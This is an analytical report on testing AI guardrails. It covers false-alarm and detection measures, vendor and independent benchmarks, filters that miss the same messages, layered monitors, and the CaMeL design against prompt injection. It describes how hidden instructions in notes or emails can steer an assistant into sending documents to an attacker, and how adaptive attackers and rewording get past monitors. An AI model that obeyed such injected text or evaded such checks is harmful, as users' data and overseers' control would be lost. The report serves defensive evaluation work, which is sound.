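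The guardrails rank differently on false alarms. SelfDefend, which asks a language model to look for harmful passages in the prompt, flagged 22% of the harmless requests that look harmful. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of them when it checked only the prompt and fewer than 5% when it also had the reply. Checking the prompt and reply together also helped Anthropic's exchange classifier, but WildGuard has to wait for the complete reply to do this.

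### A ranking in which doing nothing scores well

Wang and colleagues combined five measures into one score. On each measure, the best guardrail gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and the final score is the average of the five. Prompt Guard comes first with 0.83. GuardReasoner's prompt-checking version, which had the lowest attack success rate, comes last with 0.51, behind SmoothLLM with 0.57.

A guardrail that did nothing would get a combined score of about 0.68, ahead of seven of the 13 versions tested, because it would add no delay, use no memory and raise no false alarms. The individual measures are useful, but the combined score is not, because its equal weights let speed make up for a failure to detect anything. Operators can choose better by first setting minimum requirements (say, a false-alarm rate below 1% and a delay below half a second) and then picking the guardrail with the best detection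 rate among those that meet them.

### Delay and cost per check

Most of the guardrails added less than half a second of delay. GuardReasoner and GradientCuff added the most, and GuardReasoner also used the most memory, since it writes out its reasoning before every verdict. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that reasons in the model's internal numbers instead of in words. At the same model size as GuardReasoner, it reduced the delay from 792 to 57 milliseconds and raised the F1 score on prompts from 81 to 83 out of 100.

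Delay and computation also depend on how an operator arranges the checks. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that runs all its detectors at the same time, so the total delay is that of the slowest one. Three checks that take 40, 60 and 300 milliseconds add 400 milliseconds if they run one after another, but only 300 if they run together. Running them together doesn't reduce computation, because every check still runs on every message. Anthropic's lightweight first check saves both time and computation.

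### A vendor's benchmark and an independent one

In 2026 several companies began selling decision models. A developer defines a question in advance, such as "Is this a jailbreak attempt?", and the model returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, was one of the first such models.

On 2 October 2026 the software company Red Hat published a comparison of Jev with its own guardrails, covering safety performance, cost and delay (Cyril, 2026, *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*). Red Hat has an interest in the outcome because it develops NeMo Guardrails with the chip company NVIDIA and offers it in its paid platform, OpenShift AI (Red Hat Developer, 2026, *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails*). The benchmark article links to that platform as a related product. This doesn't make the results wrong,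 but a company that tests its own product against a rival's knows how to set up its own product well and can choose the test data.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory, offers a check from outside both companies. The researchers gave the same cases to Jev, five LLM judges and two kinds of trained classifier. They measured how each system handled unaltered text before adding attacks.

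Jev answered in 0.7 seconds, compared with 4 to 24 seconds for the LLM judges. At $0.042 per million input tokens, a million checks of 500 tokens each cost only $21. But Jev flagged 27 of 100 harmless requests, while the LLM judges flagged between 9 and 17. These requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so the false-alarm rate on everyday messages should be lower.

This estimate is based on only 100 requests, so Jev's actual false-alarm rate on such text could be anywhere from about 19% to 36%. The gap between Jev and the judges is somewhat more certain than that range suggests, because every system received the same requests.

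Jev did worse where no clear rule applies. It detected 62% of phishing emails, while three LLM judges from the GLM family detected 77% to 81%. Whether an email is phishing depends on the sender, the links and the tone together, and a model that answers one narrow question in a fraction of a second seems to weigh these less well. Jev may therefore suit a fast first check better than a final decision, as long as a slower reviewer checks what it flags.

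NVIDIA also helped to produce Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that includes NVIDIA's own Nemotron models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, says it did the analysis independently. It published its settings and the instructions it gave the models, so readers can rerun the test to check the results.

The headline figure in the Artificial Analysis benchmark is an average of F1 scores over three datasets. This average is hard to interpret because F1 depends partly on the proportion of harmful prompts in each dataset. For example, a guardrail that detects 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would score 0.92 on a benchmark dataset with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. On another of the datasets, which has 5,083 real user prompts, about 7% of them toxic, the same guardrail would score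 0.70, because false alarms on the many harmless prompts lower its precision. Artificial Analysis also reports detection and false alarms separately, and those figures are a better basis for choosing a guardrail.

### What a fixed set of prompts hides

Tests of the same guardrail can produce opposite results. In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guardrail models, Google's ShieldGemma models blocked safe text far more often than they missed unsafe text. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found the reverse: ShieldGemma 9B passed 96% of harmless prompts but caught only 32% of harmful ones. Young also found that a smaller ShieldGemma model's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% depending on which of seven instruction templates it received.

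A guardrail may also score well on a public test because the test's prompts leaked into its training data. Young compared ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate overall, got 91% of the public prompts right and 34% of the new ones. Young suspects leakage but acknowledges that the results don't prove it, since the new prompts also differ in style and may be harder.

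Part of the drop occurred because the new set had far fewer harmless prompts. By Young's totals, it had 10, compared with 500 in the public set. A guardrail that passes nearly everything gets most of the 500 right without detecting anything. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51% to 25%, but its detection was about equally poor on both sets. Working backwards from the published rates shows that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. The same calculation still shows a large drop for Qwen3Guard, from about 90% of harmful prompts caught to 36% at most.

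*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A widely used detector had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 unseen examples. Memorisation would explain this, though the unseen examples may also have contained a kind of harm that the detector wasn't built to find.

Most test sets contain too few ordinary requests to measure a low false-alarm rate. For example, a filter might wrongly block one harmless message in 2,000, which is roughly the refusal rate of Anthropic's latest weapons classifier. On a test with 805 harmless prompts, like that of Wang and colleagues, this filter would show no false alarms about two times in three, the same result as a filter that never blocks a harmless message. The tester would need 20,000 harmless messages to expect ten false alarms.

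Another gap is that Young used only English prompts, which can miss failures such as Prompt Guard's on Bengali. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) put about 350 prompts to six models in six languages and found that changing only the language could also change a judge's verdict.

A fixed list of attacks doesn't test how well a defence withstands attackers who adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such attackers. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

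### A message flagged in seven runs out of ten

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same text, so a single run may be a poor guide to how it will behave. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two older OpenAI models to pick the better answer in each of 29 pairs, repeating each question 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation but did not remove it.

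This probably overstates the problem for safety checks. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between runs, and one of the models tended to prefer whichever answer came first. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a judge graded the safety of saved replies five times and gave the same verdict all five times on 98.67% of them. Verdicts are stable on clear cases but vary on borderline ones, where an operator most needs them to be reliable.

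Suppose the clinic's assistant has a judge that checks for threats and plans to harm people. A tester runs the judge ten times on each of four invented messages.

| Message | Harmful? | Runs that flagged it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell Dr Patel I'll be waiting by her car tonight" | Yes | 10 | 1.0 |
| "How do I find out which ward my ex is on without her knowing?" | Yes | 7 | 0.7 |
| "My son says he wants to kill his brother. Is that normal at four?" | No | 4 | 0.4 |
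| "What kills head lice?" | No | 1 | 0.1 |

A tester who ran the judge once would have a 30% chance of recording the message about the ex as a miss, so two testers could honestly report different results. In the live service, someone who sent that message three times would have about a 66% chance of getting it through at least once.

Ten runs turn the verdict into a score, so the operator has to choose a threshold. At 0.5, the clinic flags both harmful messages and neither harmless one. At 0.8, it misses the harmful message about the ex, and at 0.3, it also flags the worried parent's harmless message.

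Ten runs still give only a rough score. A message flagged in seven of them could have a true flag rate of anywhere from about 40% to 89%. If the true rate is 70%, a majority vote flags the message 78% of the time with three runs and 92% of the time with 11. Yagubyan also found that a majority vote needs an average of 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. That many runs would be expensive for every live message, but they are affordable in a test, where they show which kinds of message the model judges inconsistently.

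Decision models give a score in a single run, but the score still needs a threshold. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warns against accepting the usual default of 0.50. If a model gives every bad item 0.40 and every good one 0.10, a threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, while the default misses every bad item. The solution is to choose the threshold on one group of labelled examples and measure the error rates on another, because using the same examples for both makes the error rates look lower than they are.

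Repeated runs don't reveal errors that the judge makes every time or show how much its verdicts depend on the policy's wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that judges sometimes reversed their verdicts on clear cases when the policy's wording changed but its meaning didn't.

If the judge is grading another model's replies, that model has to run repeatedly too, because regrading the same replies does not show how much a model's replies vary between runs. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, the judge's grades were consistent, but one model's low rate of unsafe replies did not recur when the researchers generated the replies again.

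### What a test report has to state

A report on the clinic's filter might contain the following entries, all invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Judge model and version, with the full wording of the policy |
| Data | 200 harmful and 800 ordinary messages, none published before; a quarter of each in Polish |
| Threshold | A score of 0.6 over ten runs, chosen on 300 other messages |
| Detection rate | 184 of 200, or 92% (95% interval: 87% to 95%) |
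| False-alarm rate | 24 of 800, or 3% (95% interval: 2.0% to 4.4%) |
| Delay and cost | Half of checks within 0.3 seconds and 95% within 1.1 seconds, at the clinic's busiest hour; cost per 1,000 messages |
| Adaptive testing | Three people, 20 hours each, free to change their approach |
| Date | 2 to 6 November 2026 |

Readers can use the raw counts to recalculate the other measures, including the precision to expect if harmful messages are much rarer in practice than the one in five used here. The average delay is not enough, because it conceals the occasional ten-second wait that will annoy patients even if the check usually takes 0.3 seconds. Artificial Analysis timed one request at a time, which allows a fair comparison between models but doesn't show how they perform when many requests arrive together.

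The report should also split the error rates by language. Suppose the filter caught 145 of the 150 harmful messages in English and 39 of the 50 in Polish. The overall detection rate is 92%, but the rate is 97% in English and 78% in Polish, and the true Polish rate could be as low as 65%. A clinic with many Polish-speaking patients would want to improve the Polish rate before launch.

If the provider changes the hosted model on 7 November, the clinic can see from the date and version in the report that it needs to repeat the test.

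## Whether several layers catch more than one: an audit of filters that disagree

A test report like the clinic's describes one filter, but operators often run several and expect a bad message that gets past one to be caught by the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A simple calculation shows how much a layer's value depends on whether it misses the same messages as the others.

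### The arithmetic of three checks

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are bad. Three checks each miss 20% of the bad messages and wrongly flag 1% of the good ones. The service blocks a message if any check flags it.

If the errors are independent, all three checks miss a bad message with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so 8 of the 1,000 bad messages pass. A good message passes all three checks with probability 0.99³ = 0.9703, so the service blocks 2.97% of the 999,000 good messages, or about 29,700. It also blocks 992 bad ones, so its precision is 992 / (992 + 29,700), or about 3%.

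A single check would let 200 bad messages pass and block 9,990 good ones. Adding the other two checks would stop 192 more bad messages but block about 19,700 more good ones, or roughly 100 good messages for each additional bad one stopped.

Suppose that all three checks share a blind spot covering 10% of the bad messages, perhaps because those 100 are in a language none of them handles well. Each check still misses 200 bad messages in total, so it misses 100 of the other 900, or one in nine. If those other misses are independent, 900 × (1/9)³ = 1.2 of them get past all three checks. With the 100 in the blind spot, about 101 bad messages pass, over 12 times as many as before. Testing each check alone wouldn't reveal the difference, because each still catches 80% of the bad messages.

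A fourth check with the same blind spot would reduce the 101 misses only to 100. *SAGE* (2026) proves more generally that extra layers can't guarantee a joint miss rate below the probability of a failure that affects them all. A much weaker check can help more. If it misses half of all bad messages, independently of the other checks, it cuts the 101 to about 51.

### Seven tools on the same web pages

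*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) compared four filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It focused on English sentences that mention gender or regional origin.

Developers use the four filters to clean the text they train models on. Two are word lists, Hatebase for slurs and Shutterstock for sexual vocabulary, and two are classifiers, Dolma and HateBERT. The three guardrails are Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

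Developers use training-data filters to choose what a model will learn from, not to screen users' messages in a live service. The audit therefore provides only indirect evidence about layering, by showing how far tools with overlapping aims agree about the same text.

Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when tools agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Suppose two tools each flag 10% of sentences. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Even then, each tool does not flag 45% of the sentences that the other flags.

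MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The list of sexual words agreed more closely with those two, at about 0.50 each. The guardrails may be reacting to the same words as the list, or they may be correctly recognising pornography, which uses those words. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

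Low agreement between two tools could mean that they catch different bad sentences, which would make them useful together. It could equally mean that one of them is often wrong.

The audit shows both possibilities among the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged. Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them. More than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters' developers had set out to cover. Qwen3Guard most often flagged non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics. But MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity or harmful portrayals of groups, which three of the filters do target.

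Those verdicts come from the guardrails, so they don't establish that the filters missed anything harmful. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 91% of those flagged by guardrails and 88.5% of those flagged by filters. These percentages aren't false-alarm rates, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the tools disagreed, and they asked whether to remove the text from training data, not whether a chatbot should be allowed to say it. The students disagreed with each other about 15% of the time.

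Some of the flagged sentences were plainly harmless. One praised the characters in a story, including an African-American drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. Another described how audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex. The guardrails also flagged some groups more often than others.

| Sentences mentioning | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
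|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they are far higher than the rates for ordinary text. This selection also makes the groups hard to compare. For example, Llama Guard flagged 96% of the sentences mentioning Central America, but the list of sexual words flagged 99% of the same sentences. Many of them may be sexual advertisements, in which case the 96% is little evidence of how Llama Guard treats a news report from Honduras.

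Even so, three guardrails from organisations on three continents have gender biases in the same direction. If one of them wrongly flags a sentence about a transgender woman, another may well flag it too, so an operator who uses a second guardrail to check the first gains less than their separate error rates suggest.

Tools that rely on vocabulary can also miss the same content. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. It contains no slur, so a list of slurs would miss it. The language model OLMo 2 also missed it, but Gemma 2 flagged it.

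### Joint misses in laboratory tests

No 2026 study appears to have measured joint misses in a live service. Joint misses are hard to find because a message that every check misses looks like any other message in the logs. In the example with the blind spot, about 969,000 messages pass and 101 of them are bad, so someone who read 10,000 of them at random would expect to find about one bad message. Researchers have instead used collections in which they already know which items are bad.

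Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the proposed actions of AI agents, which are language models that can run commands or change files. The test included 560 dangerous actions. A set of 174 regular expressions missed 13.4% of them, and one LLM judge missed 10.5%. If these misses were independent, the two checks together would be expected to miss 1.4%, and they actually missed 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would be expected to miss 1.1% together if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2%.

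Choosing judges from different companies made little difference to how much they overlapped. A judge from DeepSeek overlapped with the others about as much as three judges from a single vendor did with one another. The earlier result for factual questions was more encouraging, because a second model from another family caught some errors that the first made every time.

Yang also took each possible set of three judges from a panel of four and counted how many of their misses would be caught by adding either the pattern rules or the fourth judge. Across the four sets, the rules caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22. These counts include as misses any actions that a check only referred to a person. If referrals count as catches, the rules caught 31 and the fourth judge caught 21.

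One layer can score better without improving the stack. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the number of actions the pattern rules missed by a fifth, but every set of three judges had already caught all the newly caught actions. Operators who choose each layer by its own detection rate could repeatedly make improvements like this that don't help the stack.

The good result for rules and judges calls for some caution. The 1.3% is only seven actions, and Yang concludes that the test didn't establish independence. The rules and the three main collections came from Yang's own project. In the collection covering cloud services and other material the rules had not targeted, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions, so they could add modest protection at best. On commands collected by another team, the overlap between rules and judges was about midway between independence and the maximum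 possible. The tests also didn't include anyone trying to get past the checks.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared seven monitors more fairly than most studies do by giving them the same false-alarm rate, with each threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary messages. The study used 344 harmful requests that an open model refused in one wording and answered in another. The monitors tended to miss the versions that the model answered.

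The best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests. The best pair missed 108, but it flagged 1.8% of ordinary messages, and at that false-alarm rate the best single monitor missed 116. When Karne held each pair to a total false-alarm rate of 1%, with a flag from either monitor being enough, none of the 21 pairs beat the best single monitor. The best pair missed 163, and a stack of all seven monitors missed 184.

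Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than they would have if their errors were independent. But the best pair failed mainly because each monitor needed a stricter threshold to keep the pair's total false-alarm rate at 1%, which removed nearly all the benefit. Even with independent errors, that pair would have missed 149 requests, hardly better than 153. An operator who sees a second check catch more should first find out how much the original check would catch if it were allowed the same number of false alarms.

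False alarms can increase much more when checks affect one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna, an older open model. With only the strongest safeguard, a guard model, 3% of attacks succeeded. With all seven, 2% succeeded, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. However, the refusal rate on 100 harmless prompts rose from 26% with the guard model alone to 83% with all seven.

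Measuring the safeguards separately would not have predicted this. Tested one at a time, they refused 60 of the harmless prompts between them, but the full stack refused those and 23 more. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, so together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. With the guard model removed, the stack also caught fewer attacks than expected. Separate measurements of the other six safeguards suggested that 47% of attacks would succeed, but 57% did.

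### Using different information

The clearest way to keep checks from missing the same things is to have them examine different information. Suppose the clinic's assistant drafts an email to an outside address: "Her bloods came back positive, so we've moved her to Thursday." A pattern rule finds no record number, and an LLM judge may classify the email as a routine message about an appointment. But if the software records that the assistant opened a patient's file to write the email, a permission rule can check whether the recipient is allowed to see that file, regardless of how the email is worded.

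A comparison with the appointment book would also catch a wrong day, which the permission rule would not. Five language models given the same sentence, however, can use only that sentence and what they learned in training.

Checks that use different information can still fail together. Two checks can rely on the same faulty software, and one attack can get past several controls, as EchoLeak did in Copilot.

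### One flag or two

If any flag blocks a message, each check can block it alone. An operator can instead require two flags out of three, which reduces false alarms but misses more messages that should be blocked.

A bad message now passes if no check flags it or only one does. If errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.104, so 104 bad messages pass instead of eight. The probability that two or three checks wrongly flag a good message is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%, so the service blocks about 300 good messages instead of 29,700.

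| Flags needed to block | Bad messages that pass, independent errors | Bad messages that pass, shared blind spot | Good messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 101 | 29,700 |
| Two | 104 | 131 | 300 |
| Three | 488 | 368 | 1 |

With independent errors, requiring two flags raises precision from 3% to 75% and misses about half as many bad messages as a single check would. With the shared blind spot, requiring only one flag no longer has much advantage, since it stops 30 more bad messages than requiring two but blocks about 29,400 more good ones.

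The figures in the last column still depend on false alarms being independent, which the audit gives reason to doubt. Suppose half of each check's false alarms fall on the same 0.5% of good messages, such as those about drag performers or transgender people. All three checks flag those 4,995 messages, so the two-flag rule blocks them too. It then blocks about 5,100 good messages instead of 300, nearly all of them from people writing about those subjects.

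Voting systems have the same weakness. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes nine classifiers that decide by majority whether German tweets are harmful. They are split into three groups of three, each with its own language model and training method. The developers wanted different models to make different errors, but classifiers in the same group probably differ less. The nine votes may therefore be worth considerably fewer than nine independent ones.

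The operator doesn't have to treat every flag alike. A permission rule that finds a forbidden recipient can block the email on its own, while the operator might require two flags before blocking a joke as abusive.

Some products offer responses milder than blocking. *Guardrails*, documentation from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describes checks that can attach a label instead of blocking a message. The model then receives the message with a notice naming the problem. If the checks disagree, the most severe action applies, so a message that one check labels and another blocks is blocked.

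Sending doubtful cases to a person is another option, but it only works if someone is there to review them. One judge in Yang's test missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. An operator without reviewers who relied on the lower figure would greatly underestimate how many dangerous actions get through.

### Cheap checks first

If one flag is enough to block a message, the order of the checks doesn't affect which messages get through. The software can therefore run the fastest check first and stop as soon as any check flags the message. In Aleph Alpha's system, a pattern check takes microseconds, while a check with Llama Guard 3 takes between half a second and two seconds.

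Putting a low-compute check first often saves little work. In the example with three checks, each flags 800 bad messages and 9,990 good ones, or about 1.1% of the total, so the first check saves the next one only 1.1% of its work. It saves far more during an attack. If someone sends 400,000 copies of a message that matches a pattern, the model that needs more compute doesn't have to process any of them.

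Anthropic's two-stage filtering saves more compute on ordinary traffic, but its lightweight first check can also clear a message, in which case the second never runs. The order of the checks therefore affects what gets blocked in this design.

Order also matters if a check alters the text. Masking names before a moderation check runs may hide that a threat is aimed at a particular person. For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same safeguards in a different order as a different system.

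If the software stops at the first check that blocks a message, the operator never learns whether the later checks would have flagged it too. To measure the overlap, the software could run every check on a random 1% of messages, even after one check has blocked the message. This would show which checks rarely flag anything the others don't, but it wouldn't find bad messages that all the checks miss.

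The operator must also decide what happens when a check crashes. Aleph Alpha's default is to block the message, and the alternative is to let it through and log the error. If three checks each crash independently on 0.1% of messages, the default blocks about 3,000 messages in every million because of crashes.

### OpenGuardrails and the case for one model

The open-source guardrail in *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) instead uses one language model to detect both unsafe content and attempts at manipulation, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks. A separate component of the platform guards against data leaks by finding and masking sensitive items. GOV.UK Chat similarly checks all its output rules in one call.

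Each request to OpenGuardrails can specify which categories to check and how strict to be. A bank might look for fraudulent advice, while a site for fiction writers turns off the political category. The model's first token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the software converts the raw scores of those two tokens into a probability:

p = e^(unsafe score) / (e^(safe score) + e^(unsafe score))

If the safe score is 1.0 and the unsafe score is 1.5, p is 4.48 / (2.72 + 4.48), or 0.62. The filter flags the text if the request sets a threshold of 0.5 and lets it through if the threshold is 0.7. The operator can change the threshold without retraining or restarting anything. The setting names are easy to misread, because Wang and Li use "low" for a threshold of 0.3, which flags the most text, but elsewhere describe flagging more text as high sensitivity.

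OpenGuardrails had the highest average F1 score in all six of the developers' comparisons with other guardrails.

| Test | OpenGuardrails | Best other guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 87.1 | 85.1 |
| English replies | 88.5 | 80.5 |
| Chinese prompts | 87.4 | 85.9 |
| Chinese replies | 85.2 | 82.4 |
| Multilingual prompts | 97.3 | 85.0 |
| Multilingual replies | 97.2 | 78.1 |

It was also fast, finishing 95% of checks within 275 milliseconds. The developers had compressed the model from 14 billion parameters to the equivalent of 3.3 billion, and say it kept over 98% of its accuracy.

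The model's multilingual results are surprisingly good. Most models do best in English, but on one set of prompts this one scored 99 in Arabic and French and 90.5 in English, where several rivals beat it. The model may have seen some of the test material in training, as Young suspected of another guardrail, but we can't tell from the published results. The developers' company also sells training for the model, so an independent test would be useful.

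The system is meant to replace several others, but the tables also give no separate scores for prompt injection or jailbreaks, and none at all for the component that masks sensitive data. The evidence for handling manipulation and unsafe content in one model therefore comes mainly from results for unsafe content.

Still, a single model is simpler to run, because the operator has one threshold to set, one delay to measure and one system to retest after an update. It can also match or beat a stack of weaker checks. Suppose one model catches 90% of bad messages and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In the example with a million messages, it would miss 100 bad messages and block 9,990 good ones, while three weaker checks with a shared blind spot would miss 101 and block 29,700. Wang and Li don't report the detection and false-alarm rates needed to tell whether OpenGuardrails reaches that level.

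The design's weakness is that nothing else examines what the model misses. A gap in its training affects how it assesses both unsafe content and manipulation. A mistake in the calling application can also turn off a category, so that the model doesn't check for that content at all.

An operator can catch some of the bad messages a language model misses without adding a second model. Suppose a permission rule catches 30% of bad messages, including 30% of those the model misses, and wrongly flags one good message in 10,000. Adding the rule reduces the number of bad messages that get through from 100 to 70 and blocks about 100 more good ones. A second model with a 1% false-alarm rate would block almost 10,000 more good messages if its false alarms were independent of the first model's, and it might miss many of the same bad messages.

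## CaMeL: fixed rules on what an assistant may do with untrusted text

CaMeL is a design for assistants that can act, for example by sending email or paying bills. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in March 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It limits what can happen if a model obeys instructions hidden in an email or a web page, whereas many defences against prompt injection try to stop the model from obeying them. A permission rule can stop an email to a forbidden recipient whatever its wording, but only if the software knows which data went into the email. CaMeL therefore records which data went into every value the assistant handles.

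CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting the work between two models. A planning model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives text from emails, web pages or files. A reading model processes that text but has no tools. The planning model can refer to the reading model's output only by a placeholder, much as a masked prompt refers to a customer as `NAME_1`.

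Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out a gap in this arrangement. Although the reading model can't send emails itself, a hidden instruction can make it return the wrong address, and the assistant then sends the user's document there. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted the criticism and called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

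### One request from start to finish

In the designers' own example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planning model receives this request and a description of the available tools. It then writes a program in a restricted version of the Python language, roughly like this:

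```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", notes, type=Email)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

A conventional program, the interpreter, runs these lines in order. `ask_reader` calls the reading model, and `type=Email` means the answer must have the form of an email address. The planning model never sees the notes, the address or the document.

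The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. These tags are called capabilities (CaMeL is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), and any value calculated from others inherits their tags. Suppose an outside contractor can edit the notes, and Bob wants a budget the user has already shared with him.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
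| `notes` | A file that an outsider can edit, so untrusted | Everyone at the meeting |
| `name` | The notes, through the reading model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `address` | The notes, through the reading model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `document` | The user's files, selected using `name` | The user and Bob |

Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the policy for sending email. Suppose the policy allows an email if the user already knows the address and the recipient is allowed to read the attachment. Under this policy, the interpreter asks the user about unknown addresses, and refuses to send the email if the recipient is known but isn't allowed to read the attachment.

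| What the reading model found in the notes | Decision |
|---|---|
| Bob's usual address and the budget | Send |
| An unknown address and the budget | Ask the user |
| Bob's usual address and the company's salary list | Refuse |

The unknown address may belong to an attacker, or Bob may have changed jobs. The interpreter can't determine which, but it doesn't need to, because the policy checks whether the user already knows the address and who may read the attachment, not whether the notes look suspicious.

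An attacker who edits the notes can still influence which document is sent. If they replace the budget's name with the name of another document that Bob is allowed to read, the policy permits the email and Bob gets the wrong document.

Tracking each value separately also reduces the label creep that affects assistants such as Copilot, because the program shows that the address depends on the notes, not the budget.

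Willison explains that the split also improves privacy, because the company that runs the planning model receives only the user's request. Reading is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the user's own computer may be able to do it. An operator worried about thefts like those Dragos found could then keep its documents away from outside providers.

### What is guaranteed, and on what assumptions

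CaMeL gives two guarantees, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely. Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this paper. One guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means that the assistant makes only the tool calls set out in the program, and that only the user's request and other trusted information determine the program. Untrusted text can still select between branches already in the program. If the program emails Bob when the notes mention a deadline and Ana when they don't, whoever edits the notes can choose between Bob and Ana but can't add a third recipient.

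The other guarantee is that the interpreter checks the operator's policies before every tool call, using the tags on the values involved. Neither guarantee depends on how well the reading model resists manipulation, so an attacker gains nothing by trying more often. Defences inside a model, by contrast, weaken with repeated attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

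These guarantees rest on several assumptions. The user's request has to be trustworthy, because the planning model treats all of it as instructions, including anything the user has pasted from a web page. Each source also needs the right tag. If an operator marks a shared folder as trusted and strangers can add files to it, the interpreter will apply the wrong rules without any warning. The policies also have to prohibit harmful actions, because the system doesn't protect against actions they permit.

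The interpreter also has to track every influence correctly, and CaMeL's doesn't always do so. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found cases in which private information could affect an allowed action without the tags recording it. "Guaranteed by design" therefore describes the architecture better than the published code. CaMeL also has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete, and its designers call work towards one a "crucial direction".

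To close this gap, Garby and colleagues wrote LLMbda, a small programming language for assistants. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that an observer can learn nothing forbidden from a program's results, except what the observer can infer from whether the program finishes. The language also lets a program mark an untrusted value as trusted. This weakens the protection, but a reviewer can see exactly where it happens.

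### What the AgentDojo tests found

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates an assistant's work with email, calendars, files, Slack messages, bank accounts and travel bookings. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, which testers hide in the text the assistant reads. Combining tasks with goals gives 949 attack tests in the current version.

Narisetty and colleagues report that, in the latest version of the CaMeL paper, an assistant using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Some accounts still give an older completion rate of 67%.

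No attack of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. Garby and colleagues explain the two successes that AgentDojo's scoring counted. In one, the user had told the assistant to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the scoring software wrongly counted the quotation as obeying the attacker.

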